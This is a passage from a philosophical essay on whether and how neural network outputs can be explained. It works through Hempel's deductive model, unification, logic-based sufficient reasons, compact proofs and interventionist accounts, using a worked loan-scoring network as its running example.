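Hempel's critics used the flagpole's shadow to show that a valid deduction can infer a cause from its effect. The same is possible in the loan network. Suppose a clerk knows that the applicant scored −2 and has a debt of 4, but has lost the record of her income. By L1, h2 = 4 − 3 = 1. By L2, −2 = h1 − 2 − 1, so h1 = 1. Since h1 is above zero, it must equal her income minus her debt, so her income is 5.

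The clerk's deduction doesn't explain why the applicant earns 5, even though it meets Hempel's conditions because its premises are true and it requires the network's formulas. She earns 5 because of her job, and she would earn the same if she had never applied for a loan.

Networks sometimes discard the information needed to deduce an input from an output. If her income had been 3, h1 would have been 0 and the score −3, the same as for anyone with her debt and an income up to 4, so the clerk could not have worked out her income. This does not solve the problem, because whether an income can be deduced from a score depends on the numbers in the case, while a score never explains an income.

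Erasmus and colleagues could reasonably insist that the explanandum always be an output, because the network computes scores from incomes, not the reverse. But this requirement does not follow from the DN model, because Hempel's conditions do not mention what produces what.

The applicant's month of birth is like the hex in the hexed salt example, because the network gives it a weight of zero. Suppose she was born in March. The network gives a score below 0 to everyone born in March with an income of 5 and a debt of 4. This true generalisation, together with the facts about her and the bank's rule, entails the refusal. We can also use it to predict correctly what would happen to other people born in March with the same income and debt.

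Erasmus and colleagues say of the hexed salt example that irrelevant premises may make a DN explanation much worse but do not defeat it. Only a false premise would, such as the claim that only hexed salt dissolves. The generalisation about March is true, so on their view the bank could cite it and still have explained the refusal, though badly. The applicant would probably conclude that her birthday had counted against her, even though nothing the bank had told her was false.

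For single outputs, the complexity of accurate networks is often irrelevant in this way, though they add that it is not. If an applicant has a debt of 2, then h2 is 0, so the −2 that multiplies it has no effect. Her score would be the same if that weight were −50, but a full record of her case still includes it. Large networks made of similar units usually have many units at zero for any given input, so a complete computation will include much that made no difference to the output.

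Erasmus and colleagues concede that their account may inherit the problems of direction and relevance, and that James Woodward's account, which asks how the outcome would change if someone intervened, might help. They decline to adopt it because Woodward also wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", which they consider a matter of the quality of an explanation. Their reason may hold for some cases of irrelevance, but it fails for direction, because the clerk's deduction does not explain her income even badly.

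### Whether weights can be laws

Páez thinks the DN account of networks fails even without these counterexamples. He argues that the claim that networks are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, because every output has something that produced it. Erasmus and colleagues agree that this meaning would make the claim trivial, and say they mean explanations people can write down. Páez replies that nobody can write down a true one, partly because a trained network contains no laws.

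He relies on Hempel's rule that a statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts is not a law. He says a description of a trained network is exactly such a list, stating that one weight is 0.3, another is −2, and so on. A network is also a tool custom-made for one purpose, and the features it uses may not correspond to anything outside its data.

The weights are particular facts, but L1 and L2 also give the score for any income and debt that someone might enter, including combinations that no applicant has ever had. If our applicant had earned 7, for example, h1 would have been 3, the score would have been 0, and the bank would have approved her. Hempel separated laws from accidental truths, like the one about the bald members of the school board, by whether they support counterfactual claims like this one, and the network's function does.

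Each entry in the list is general, even if the list is finite. If the bank accepts only whole numbers, there are 11 possible incomes and 11 possible debts, which make 121 combinations. The entry "An income of 5 with a debt of 4 scores −2" applies to every applicant with those figures, however many there are. Hempel's worry was about lists of individuals that already include the one whose case needs explaining, but this list contains only combinations of income and debt.

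Páez's claim that there is nothing general in a network contradicts what he says earlier in the same chapter. He argues there that the four models cannot explain a whole network because they explain only particular events. He writes that a network allows infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs, and that this makes it "akin to a law of nature".

Páez next objects that no lawful link holds between classes of inputs and outputs. He says that no class of inputs always leads to the correct decision, and that even the same inputs may not always produce the same decision. But the explanandum is the output the network gave, whether or not it was correct. A fixed network of this kind also gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Páez accepts this a few pages later, when he rejects inductive-statistical explanations on the ground that a trained model does not behave randomly.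 The results of training do vary, so two networks trained on the same features can give different decisions for the same applicant, but each network has its own function, and only one produced the refusal being explained. Chatbots usually pick each word at random from probabilities that the network computes, so the deduction can explain those probabilities but not which word was picked.

The loan network even has an exceptionless link that anyone can state, that nobody with a debt above 5 gets a loan. Páez's argument is stronger for large networks. Nobody can say, in terms a radiologist would use, exactly which mammograms the network will classify as dense. He attributes this partly to nonlinearity, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the others. But the effect of adding mass to one body also depends on the mass of the other and the distance between them, and physicists still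 have a law of gravity. The network's exact function is as strict as any law, but people can't understand it, and the generalisations they can understand have exceptions.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify the weights. Different settings of a network's weights can produce the same outputs. A model is identifiable only if enough training data would rule out all settings but one, and networks usually aren't identifiable. Páez concludes that we can't know which of many equivalent models produced an output, and so can't give a true description of that model.

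The loan network illustrates his point. If we double the weights going into h1, so that it computes max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2), and halve the weight coming out, every applicant's score stays the same. No amount of data about applicants and scores could therefore reveal which version the bank uses, but the bank can open the file and read the weights. Identifiability concerns what one can infer about weights from data, whereas Erasmus and colleagues start with a given network and read its weights. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that networks are "structurally transparent" even though their inner workings elude understanding.

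The objection does apply to people without access to the file. An applicant, a journalist or a court may see only inputs and outputs, which aren't enough to tell the two versions apart. This obstacle is serious, but it comes from the bank's secrecy and would disappear if the bank published the weights.

Schuster and Boge doubt that a network instantiates a law, but they give the point only one sentence and cite Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*. Prasetya accepts that networks are explainable on the DN model and objects only on unificationist grounds. Schuster and Boge also complain that the DN account is unconnected to what researchers in explainable AI do. This is true of the derivation, which no popular explanation method tries to produce, but it is less fair to the account of interpretation, which covers many of those methods. Schuster and Boge see more promise in recent attempts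 to extract short formulas from a network's hidden layers, since these might explain law-like patterns that the network has found.

A better argument for this scepticism comes from Hempel and Oppenheim. L1 and L2 refer to one bank's network, but fundamental laws may not refer to particular objects. We could remove the reference by saying that anything that computes this function gives −2 for an income of 5 and a debt of 4. That statement is general, but it is true by arithmetic alone. Hempel and Oppenheim allowed such statements among the laws in an explanation only if the laws taken together have factual content, which arithmetic alone lacks.

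A defender of the DN account can meet this requirement by putting the weights among the conditions, where Hempel's model places particular facts. The relevant fact would be "the bank's computer runs this program with these weights." The laws would then be arithmetic plus the physical laws that govern the computer's circuits. This makes the explanation longer, but by the indefeasibility thesis its length doesn't matter. The explanation would also include the circuits, which Erasmus and colleagues hoped to leave out.

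Most people would not insist on this. "This key opens this lock" is about two particular objects, yet a locksmith can use it to explain why the door opened. A fixed function that determines the output for every possible input supports predictions and what-if claims in the same way, as long as nobody retrains the network. Its scope is narrow, and Erasmus and Brunet (2022) acknowledge in *Interpretability and Unification* that a description of a network may explain only that network's outputs. If narrow scope is the only objection, the function seems law-like enough. But neither this relaxed reading nor the strict one with the circuits rules out the premise about people born in March, which stays true and still entails the refusal.

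## The view that a good deduction must leave things out

A valid deduction stays valid when someone adds a premise, so Hempel's conditions allow the bank to cite the applicant's month of birth. Some philosophers and computer scientists agree with Hempel that explaining means deducing, but think a good deduction must also be economical. Philip Kitcher wanted scientists to use as few kinds of argument as possible. Researchers in logic-based explainability remove every fact about the input that the deduction doesn't need, and other researchers look for short proofs of what a network does.

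### Many conclusions from few patterns

Prasetya describes an argument pattern in Kitcher's sense as a set of sentences containing dummy letters, instructions for filling in the letters, and a note of which sentences are premises and which are conclusions. An example sentence from genetics is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A stands for a version of a gene and "homozygous" means having two copies of it. The loan network's formulas can also serve as a pattern, with x1 and x2 as dummy letters for an applicant's income and debt.

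A set of patterns unifies well if it is small, yields a wide range of conclusions and is stringent, meaning that its instructions allow few substitutions for the letters in the patterns. Without the last condition, anyone could claim to derive everything from the single pattern "If P, then Q; P; therefore Q" by substituting any sentences they like for P and Q. Newtonian mechanics does well on all three criteria. Its letters stand only for quantities such as masses, positions and velocities, and a few laws yield the orbits of planets, the flight of cannonballs and the tides.

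Kitcher used this idea against the counterexamples to Hempel. If we cite the hex to explain why hexed salt dissolves, we need a separate pattern for ordinary salt, while one pattern about salt covers both. A bank that cited birth months would need twelve patterns to explain what it can explain with one. In the flagpole case, we already explain the heights of poles by how people made them, and we need that pattern anyway for poles that cast no shadow. Deriving heights from shadows would add a pattern without adding conclusions. The clerk's deduction of the applicant's income from her score fails in the same way, because no bank has ever scored most people's incomes and we need another pattern to explain them anyway.

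### A network's weights as premises

Prasetya uses the mammogram network to argue that networks do badly by Kitcher's standard. The network's pattern is stringent, because only the numbers for an image's pixels can replace the letters. But all its conclusions are about breast density, and its premises include every weight in the network. Prasetya rejects joining the weights with "and" to count them as a single premise, calling this gerrymandering. Extra premises make a pattern worse at unifying, so the indefeasibility thesis (that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable) is false on Kitcher's account.

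Erasmus and Brunet grant that a long description of one network may reduce unification. They reply that a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, even if it advances understanding less. They also say that Kitcher was judging whole theories, and that AI research contains a fair amount of unification. For example, researchers use gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting weights, on many kinds of network. The ResNet-18 design behind the mammogram network can also sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

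Erasmus and Brunet can save the indefeasibility thesis by replying that some explanations are merely unimpressive, but they then lose what made unification attractive, which was its ability to exclude bad derivations. Kitcher counted a derivation as an explanation only if it belongs to the set that best unifies our beliefs, and he relied on this condition to reject the hexed salt and flagpole derivations. If derivations from less unifying sets also explain, then so do the twelve birth-month patterns and the clerk's deduction.

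Their point about shared designs conflicts with the demand for stringency. If letters stand for the weights as well as the pixels, one short pattern covers every ResNet-18. But with suitable weights, that pattern would yield almost any classification of almost any image, which makes it nearly as permissive as "If P, then Q". If the pattern includes the weights themselves, it is strict but enormous and narrow, as Prasetya says. Newton's pattern also needs each planet's mass and position, but those values help explain much else, whereas a weight matters only inside its network.

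Still, Prasetya hasn't shown that a network's outputs are impossible to explain. Kitcher's standard is comparative, so a huge set of premises fails only if a smaller set yields the same conclusions. Prasetya allows that all the weights might follow from a few principles. The dispute then depends on how far researchers can compress a particular network, which no philosophical account of explanation can settle in advance.

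### The facts that settle an output

Researchers in logic-based explainability leave the network's function as it is and trim the facts about the input. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, gives the formal definition. Take a network f, an actual input v, and a set S of features, such as income and debt. S is sufficient if this holds:

for every possible input x, if x agrees with v on all the features in S, then f(x) = f(v)

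A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would break the guarantee. Marques-Silva calls a minimal set an abductive explanation, while Darwiche and Ji (2022) call it a sufficient reason in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*.

Suppose that incomes and debts can each be anything from 0 to 10. The applicant's income of 5 is not sufficient for her refusal, because someone with the same income and no debt would score 5 − 0 − 1 = 4. Her debt of 4 is not sufficient either, because with an income of 7 she would score 0 and get the loan. Together, the two figures give a score of −2 whatever her birth month, so her sufficient reason consists of both. Birth month cannot be part of any sufficient reason in this network, because any inputs that guarantee an output with it also guarantee that output without it.

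This gives the bank a tidier deductive explanation than before. The conditions are that her income is 5 and her debt is 4. The general premise is that the bank's network refuses every applicant with those figures, which is true for every input anyone could enter. The explanation meets all of Hempel's requirements about as well as the full derivation did, and it has no idle conditions. The definition also rules out the clerk's backward deduction, because it allows only inputs to explain and only outputs to be explained. This solves the problem of direction by a stipulation that is reasonable for networks.

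The explanation is grounded but not faithful, since it leaves out the hidden units. It is also not very informative. The applicant learns that the bank refuses everyone with her exact income and debt, so her birthday did not count against her, but she learns little else. Marques-Silva describes a remedy, the inflated explanation, which replaces single values with ranges. In her case, the bank refuses everyone with an income below 7 and a debt of 4 or more. This rule still entails her refusal and covers many more people.

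One decision can have several sufficient reasons. An applicant with an income of 0 and a debt of 6 fails on either figure alone, since nobody with no income or with a debt above 5 gets a loan. Darwiche and Ji give the example of Luna, an applicant to an academic programme who has applied before, comes from a rich hometown, and has good grades, some work experience and a pass in the entrance exam. The classifier admits her, and its decision has four sufficient reasons, each made up of three facts. One is her exam, grades and hometown, and another is her grades, work experience and hometown. Her hometown is in all four, and she would not have got in without it, so Darwiche and Ji call the decision biased. Someone who saw only one of the four reasons could not tell that her hometown was indispensable and her grades were not.

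Explanations need this trimming even when people regard the model as self-explanatory. The obvious explanation of a decision tree's output is the branch that leads to it, but Marques-Silva reports that such branches can contain any number of tests that were not needed to determine the output.

### Which inputs count as possible

The definition covers "every possible input", and somebody has to decide what is possible. If no income can exceed 6, the best score anyone with a debt of 4 can get is 6 − 4 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the debt is sufficient by itself. The bank can now say that it refuses everyone with a debt of 4, although the network has not changed.

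Whether that is a good explanation depends on why incomes stop at 6. If the application form accepts no higher figure, the rule holds for every possible application. If richer people haven't applied yet, the rule resembles Hempel's generalisation about the bald members of the school board, and it wrongly implies that the bank would have refused the applicant even with an income of 8.

With images, the possible inputs include every arrangement of pixels, and most of these look like static. Marques-Silva mentions work on inferring which inputs are realistic and ignoring the rest. For large networks, researchers more often consider only inputs close to the actual one. In the loan example, we might let each figure change by at most 1. The debt of 4 is then sufficient by itself again for refusal, since no income from 4 to 6 is enough for approval. The income of 5 is not sufficient by itself, because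 with a debt of 3 the applicant would score 1 and be approved.

If we let each figure change by at most 0.4, the highest possible score is −0.4, for an income of 5.4 and a debt of 3.6. Every applicant in this range is refused, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for the refusal. The same can happen with images, and Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, compute average explanation sizes only from images whose classification can change within the permitted range.

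The same refusal therefore has three different sufficient reasons, each correct for its own range of inputs. A bank that cites only the debt, without stating the range, makes a false claim about its network.

### How software finds a reason

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) showed how to compute such reasons for neural networks. The method translates the network into equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit that records whether the unit's total is above zero. A program called a solver then either finds values that satisfy all these constraints or proves that there are none. To test whether a set of features is sufficient, the method fixes those features at their actual values and uses the solver to search for an input with a different output.

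The procedure starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. In the loan example, where incomes go up to 10, it might free the applicant's birth month first. The solver proves that nobody with an income of 5 and a debt of 4 gets a loan, so birth month stays free. When the procedure frees her income, the solver finds an approved applicant with a debt of 4 and an income of 7, so her income must stay fixed. Her debt must stay fixed too, because when it is freed the solver finds an approved applicant with an income of 5 and no debt.

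The order in which features are freed can affect the result. For the applicant with an income of 0 and a debt of 6, freeing the income first leaves the debt as the reason, while freeing the debt first leaves the income. Testing each feature separately and then freeing every one that passes is unsafe, because either of this applicant's figures can vary while the other stays fixed without changing the refusal, but if both vary, some combinations get a loan.

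Ignatiev and colleagues found that the order in which they freed pixels affected their explanations for images of handwritten digits. When they went from the top left corner to the bottom right, the pixels that remained fixed were mostly at the bottom. They called this "perfectly correct from the logical perspective" but admitted that it gave no reasonable hint of why the network classified an image as a 1 or a 3. Starting with the pixels farthest from the centre gave results they considered more reasonable. All of these explanations are minimal, so people have to choose between them on grounds other than logic.

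A minimal set need not be the smallest one. In an example from Boumazouza and colleagues, two features form a minimal set, but a third feature is sufficient by itself. Finding a minimal set takes one solver query per feature, whereas finding the smallest can take exponentially many.

Each question can also be very hard to answer. Every hidden unit is either at zero or above it, so the loan network, with two hidden units, has at most four combinations to consider. Each extra unit doubles that maximum. Solvers rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case their running time still grows exponentially.

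### From 20 hidden units to 230,000

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. On small datasets with 9 to 32 features, their better solver usually found a minimal reason in less than a second, and that reason contained about 60% of the features on average. For digit images, which have 784 pixels each, finding a minimal reason took about 53 seconds. It contained 64% of the pixels, and an hour was not enough to find a smallest reason for any image.

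De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, worked with networks of up to 230,000 hidden units and 17 million weights. They allowed each pixel of a digit to change by up to a quarter of the brightness scale. On their largest network, the standard procedure took about four hours per image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels, averaged over three images. It found no input with a different output. The procedure keeps any pixel it cannot show to be unnecessary, and the solver ran out of time on every pixel it kept. The pixels it kept are therefore sufficient, but nobody knows how many are necessary.

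They proposed separating pixels where the solver finds a different output from pixels where it runs out of time, and letting the undecided pixels vary in later queries. This took about 74 minutes per image. The results contained 457 pixels on average, and for 207 of them the solver had found an input that the network classified differently. Users can at least tell which pixels the solver showed to matter and which it left undecided.

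Other researchers save time by using approximations. Boumazouza and colleagues calculate limits on how far the outputs can move when many pixels vary together, which lets them free whole groups of pixels at once. For one network that classifies traffic signs, their method took 7.4 seconds and kept 322 features, while the leading earlier method took 185 seconds and kept 338. They believe they also computed the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, though a small one. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues search for reasons on a smaller, simplified version of the network, then refine it. They note that all such methods depend on verification software, which still can't handle state-of-the-art models.

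Computing explanations faster will not make them shorter. Few people can use a list of 322 features, even one that provably determines the output. Marques-Silva acknowledges that sufficient reasons can be much larger than a person can understand, and describes research on probabilistic versions, which allow a small chance that the output would differ. These can be shorter, but they are similar to Hempel's inductive-statistical explanations rather than his deductive ones.

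### Shorter proofs of what a network does

A sufficient reason shortens the list of conditions, but proving that it is sufficient may take hours of computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to shorten the proof. They reason that people who understand how a network works should need fewer steps to prove what it does.

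The loan network shows why this is plausible. Suppose we want to prove that nobody with a debt above 5 gets a loan. If the bank accepts only whole numbers, we can run the network on all 660 combinations of such a debt with an income and a birth month. We can also prove it from the formulas. With a debt above 5, h1 is below 5 because incomes stop at 10, and h2 is above 2. The score is therefore below 5 − 4 − 1 = 0. This proof takes only two lines, and it also shows that high debt lowers the score in two ways, by reducing h1 and by increasing h2.

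Gross and colleagues studied a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting points, and these were right 99.92% of the time on average. They wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, which is a fact about the whole network and not about a single output. Because the task is purely mathematical, the network's accuracy doesn't depend on anything like the behaviour of borrowers.

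They first worked out how the network does the task. Its attention mechanism determines how much each of the four numbers contributes to the answer. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The network then copies whatever it attends to, so its answer is nearly always the largest number.

The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on each of the roughly 17 million inputs. It establishes the network's exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. *Evaluating Explanations* equates this proof with the "straightforward explanation", the full record of the computation.

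A second proof uses the network's structure. The attention mechanism averages its inputs, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It needs about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than the first, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

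Still shorter proofs avoid checking each case by using the fact that larger numbers receive more attention. The best of these guarantees an accuracy of at least 70.2% with about 2^21 operations. Without one of the mathematical tricks that Gross and colleagues devised, the guarantee falls to 34.9%, and some versions guarantee almost nothing, although the network's actual accuracy is unchanged.

The loan network shows how this happens. In the two-line proof, we used the applicant's debt to limit both h1 and h2. If we had treated them separately and said only that h1 is at most 10, we could have concluded only that the score is below 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, which is true but doesn't rule out approval. The worst cases for h1 and h2 never occur together, but a proof that ignores their connection has to allow for both at once.

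Such slack accumulates in a larger network. The transformer's bias toward larger numbers comes from several grids of weights multiplied together, whose product is very close to a simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified each grid separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, some facts about large networks have no short proof.

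Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, the shorter proofs tended to use more knowledge of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were stronger for networks that fitted the researchers' simplified description more closely. A strong guarantee is therefore useful evidence that a description is faithful, because a description that merely sounds right would not produce one. But the transformer has one layer and does a very simple task, and Gross and colleagues say that their proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

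*Evaluating Explanations* nevertheless considers compact proofs promising, because they reward accuracy and simplicity together. It treats a good explanation as a compression, a short description that uses regularities in what people observe. Citing Hempel and Oppenheim, it also lists appeal to general laws as a virtue, though it doesn't require every explanation to be a valid deduction from such laws. Getting useful guarantees for much larger models remains an open problem.

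### Measuring surprise instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that anyone will solve that problem. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that nobody has reason to expect. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of π's decimal digits are zeros, though that is the obvious guess for digits with no known pattern.

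ARC proposes to accept such arguments as explanations. Someone giving a heuristic explanation describes some structure in a network and assumes there is no other structure until more is found. Finding more can change the conclusion, as it can in Hempel's statistical explanations but not in a valid deduction.

To compare such explanations, ARC adds up two amounts, both measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

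The first amount counts the arbitrary details one has to accept in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the phenomenon would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. A fact with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and a fact with a probability of 1/4 carries two.

ARC's example is a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight inputs, each true or false, which makes 256 combinations, and its output is "true" for all of them. With no explanation, each output could have gone either way, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Suppose someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs. That observation takes 1 bit to state, and the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), about 106.25 bits, for a total of 107.25 bits.

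The full explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true and the final OR gate always outputs "true". Describing how the gates in the two halves match takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. The best explanation here is also a proof. By ARC's measure, the observation about the last gate partly explains the output without proving that it is always "true".

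Under this method, the bank's explanation would score worse for mentioning birth months, because the extra detail adds bits without making any refusal less surprising. The method also gives a conditional answer to Prasetya's dispute with Erasmus and Brunet. ARC asks whether a lookup table, which lists an output for each input, can explain a network that has memorised facts, and answers that the table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. By the same reasoning, the full list of weights would explain a network that nobody could compress, but any shorter account that left no more surprise would be better.

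ARC has tested the approach on the transformer that picks the largest number. ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the minimums Gross and colleagues could prove. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC researchers calculated estimates of the average error of wide, simple networks with less work than running the networks on random inputs. However, these networks had random weights, so they lacked the structure from training that people want explained.

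Compression alone also does not solve the flagpole problem. Someone who knows the debts and scores of all the bank's approved applicants can calculate each applicant's income. The scores therefore remove all surprise about those incomes, yet nobody earns what they do because of a score. ARC avoids this result by applying its measure only to the behaviour of networks, but the measure does not distinguish what produces an output from what only allows someone to infer it.

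## The view that an explanation must say what would have changed the output

James Woodward and other interventionists hold that to explain something is to describe what it depends on. On this view, the bank has explained the refusal once it can say what it would have decided if the applicant's figures had been different. A short deduction can fail to show this dependence, and so can a low total of surprise.

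### Changing one thing at a time

An intervention, in Woodward's sense, changes one quantity and affects the outcome only through that quantity. Raising the income figure in the applicant's file and leaving the rest alone is an intervention on her income. If she found a better job and also paid off half her debt, her new score wouldn't show how much the extra income had changed it.

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes the definition that Woodward gave in 2003. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one needs a generalisation G that relates changes in X to changes in Y, together with the fact that X has the value x. These count as an explanation if they meet three conditions:

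G and the fact about X are true, or approximately true

According to G, Y has the value y when an intervention sets X to x

Some intervention would give X another value, x′, and G correctly states the different value, y′, that Y would then have

The statement "With a debt of 4, the bank approves incomes of 7 or more and refuses lower ones" meets this requirement. It implies a refusal at an income of 5 and an approval at 7, and the network outputs both decisions. The applicant's sufficient reason fails because it covers only people with her income and debt, all of whom the bank refuses, so it doesn't say what would have led to an approval.

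Buijsman finds a similar gap in LORE, a tool that describes a system's decisions with rules. In his example, one rule is that the system refuses a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car. LORE adds separately that an income above 900 would get approval. No single rule covers both cases, so the explanation doesn't show what happens at 850.

Woodward's definition only requires the generalisation to stay true under some interventions, a property he calls invariance. It does not mention laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with Hooke's law, the generalisation that a spring's force is proportional to how far it is stretched. The law fails if someone stretches the spring too far, but it still explains the force within its range. The loan network's formulas hold for every income and debt the bank accepts, until the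 bank retrains the network. An interventionist can therefore use them in an explanation without deciding whether they are laws.

The words "approximately true" also allow rules of thumb that could not be premises of a sound deduction because they are sometimes wrong. For example, the rule "The bank requires an income of at least twice the debt" correctly implies that the applicant would get the loan with an income of 8, but it is wrong about an income of 7.

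### Refused rather than what?

Buijsman agrees with many philosophers that when we ask why something happened, we are asking why it happened rather than something else that might have. A full answer then has the form "the network gave this output rather than that one because it received this input rather than that one."

Suppose the applicant's neighbour has the same debt of 4, earns 7 and got the loan. If she asks why the bank refused her and approved him, the answer is her income. If she asks the same about her sister, who earns 5, has a debt of 2 and also got the loan, the answer is her debt. Both answers are correct, so a bank that chooses a comparison without stating it also chooses which factor to blame. The mammogram network's four categories allow more comparisons, and the features that distinguish a dense image from a heterogeneous one may not be those that distinguish it from a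 fatty one.

Buijsman notes that the philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi had already used Woodward's definition to build a framework for explaining machine learning predictions. They treat explanation as a game in which someone asks what-if questions about a prediction until she can answer them herself. They object that LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of scoring inputs, don't let her choose what the prediction is compared with. Both methods usually compare it with the model's average output, which leaves little to explain for anyone whose result is close to average.

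### Birth months and overwritten scores

Changing the applicant's birth month never changes her score, so the month doesn't belong in the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy excludes the birth-control pills for the same reason. But the test has to apply to each input separately, because Woodward's definition allows X to stand for several variables together. Income, debt and birth month would pass as a group because changing the income changes the output.

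The clerk's backward deduction, from score to income, fails when he changes the score. Suppose he changes the score in the applicant's file from −2 to 0. With her debt of 4, the network's formulas now give an income of 7, but she still earns 5. If he instead enters an income of 7 and runs the network again, the score changes to 0.

Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, applies the same test to the flagpole. Blocking the sunlight with a barrier changes the shadow but not the pole. He concedes that "intervention" is a causal notion that already assumes a direction. The test can therefore show which of two things explains the other, but it doesn't explain what causal direction is.

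For a network's output, the relevant direction of explanation is the one inside the system, from input to output. Buijsman points out that if an algorithm calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow helps explain the algorithm's output, though it still doesn't explain the height of the pole.

### Deeper and shallower explanations

Woodward's definition requires only one changed case. Buijsman thinks such a case explains something only if it suggests a wider rule. If the Earth had been far heavier, a baseball that broke a window would have fallen to the ground before reaching it, but this helps only people who know how gravity works. Similarly, an applicant who hears only that an income of 7 would have got her the loan may conclude that 7 is always enough, even though she would need 10 if she had a debt of 5.

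Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a system that advised on insulin doses. Participants who saw two contrasting examples with each decision did no better than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor behind the advice but no better at predicting what the system would advise next, possibly because each rule covered only a single decision.

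Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock call an explanation deeper if it answers more what-if questions about the same outcome. Newton's law of gravitation explains the speed of a falling stone more deeply than Galileo's law does, because it also implies how the speed would differ on a heavier planet. By this measure, the full rule about minimum incomes is deeper than "with a debt of 4, you need 7", since it also covers changes in debt.

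By this standard, the complete list of weights should be a deeper explanation than anything a person could read, because it answers every what-if question about the inputs. Critics of Woodward have raised the same problem in physics, where the most detailed description always seems to count as the deepest explanation. Buijsman replies that an explanation should also use abstract terms. If a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one, "it was red" explains more than "it was scarlet", because the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson. Buijsman calls one description more abstract than another if the second implies the first but not the reverse. He applies this to a classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel a banana. "The picture is mostly yellow" is more abstract than a list of pixel values, and probably also correct about more pictures.

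An explanation can be too abstract. "The pigeon saw something stimulating", where "stimulating" covers anything red, food or a tickle on the chin, is even more abstract, but it includes possibilities that had nothing to do with this peck. Buijsman therefore also asks for specificity, which excludes such possibilities.

He also considers an explanation deeper if it is more accurate and has more breadth, which partly means that it covers more kinds of system. One network recognised tench, a freshwater fish, by the fingers in the picture, because most of its training photographs of the fish showed anglers holding their catch. This can be explained by networks' tendency to pick up irrelevant features that accompany the right answer. The same explanation covers a recruitment system that rejects women for engineering jobs.

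Woodward would not count this as extra depth because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he holds that covering more systems adds nothing by itself. If we join Boyle's law of gases to Galileo's law, the result covers falling stones as well as gases, but we learn nothing new about the pressure of a gas. His view seems right for the tench too. The explanation is deeper because it implies what would have happened if the training photographs had shown the fish without hands, and it would imply this even if no other network had ever made such a mistake.

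### A network without causes

The interventionists discussed so far treat the input as a cause of the output. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, keeps their what-if questions but denies that the input causes the output. He argues that training fits a function to data, and that a function is an abstract object, like the number 7. He says the same of software in general. A program is a specification that many computers can run. If a damaged chip gives the wrong result, we say that the computer failed to follow the program, so the program can't be identical to what happens in any one computer. Because abstract objects don't cause anything, Buijsman concludes that the causal-mechanical explanations Erasmus and colleagues thought they could give for the mammogram network do not strictly apply.

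Buijsman replaces causation with dependence. For example, a network's score depends on the income it takes as input because a different income can give a different score, and a change in income can affect the score only through the function the network computes. Buijsman argues that changing a network's input meets all four of Woodward's formal conditions for an intervention if the word "cause" is removed from them. On this view, explanations of outputs resemble explanations in mathematics, which philosophers have already tried to account for without causes.

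Some what-if questions are puzzling, however, because mathematical facts could not have been otherwise. We can answer "What if her income had been 7?" by computing the function's value at another point. But an engineer might ask what the score would have been if h2 had been 0 while the debt was still 4. When the debt is 4, h2 is by definition max(0, 4 − 3) = 1, so it cannot be 0.

Buijsman borrows a solution from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who allow impossible situations as well as possible ones. "If A had been true, B would have been true" holds if some situation with both A and B is more similar to the actual one than any situation with A but not B. In the situation most similar to the engineer's, only h2 is changed. The score is then 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the bank approves the loan.

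The answer is right, but "leaves everything else alone" is hard to apply to arithmetic. If 4 − 3 were 0, it is unclear what the 5 − 4 in h1 would be. The engineer avoids this problem by overwriting one stored number and running the rest of the program.

### Where the direction comes from

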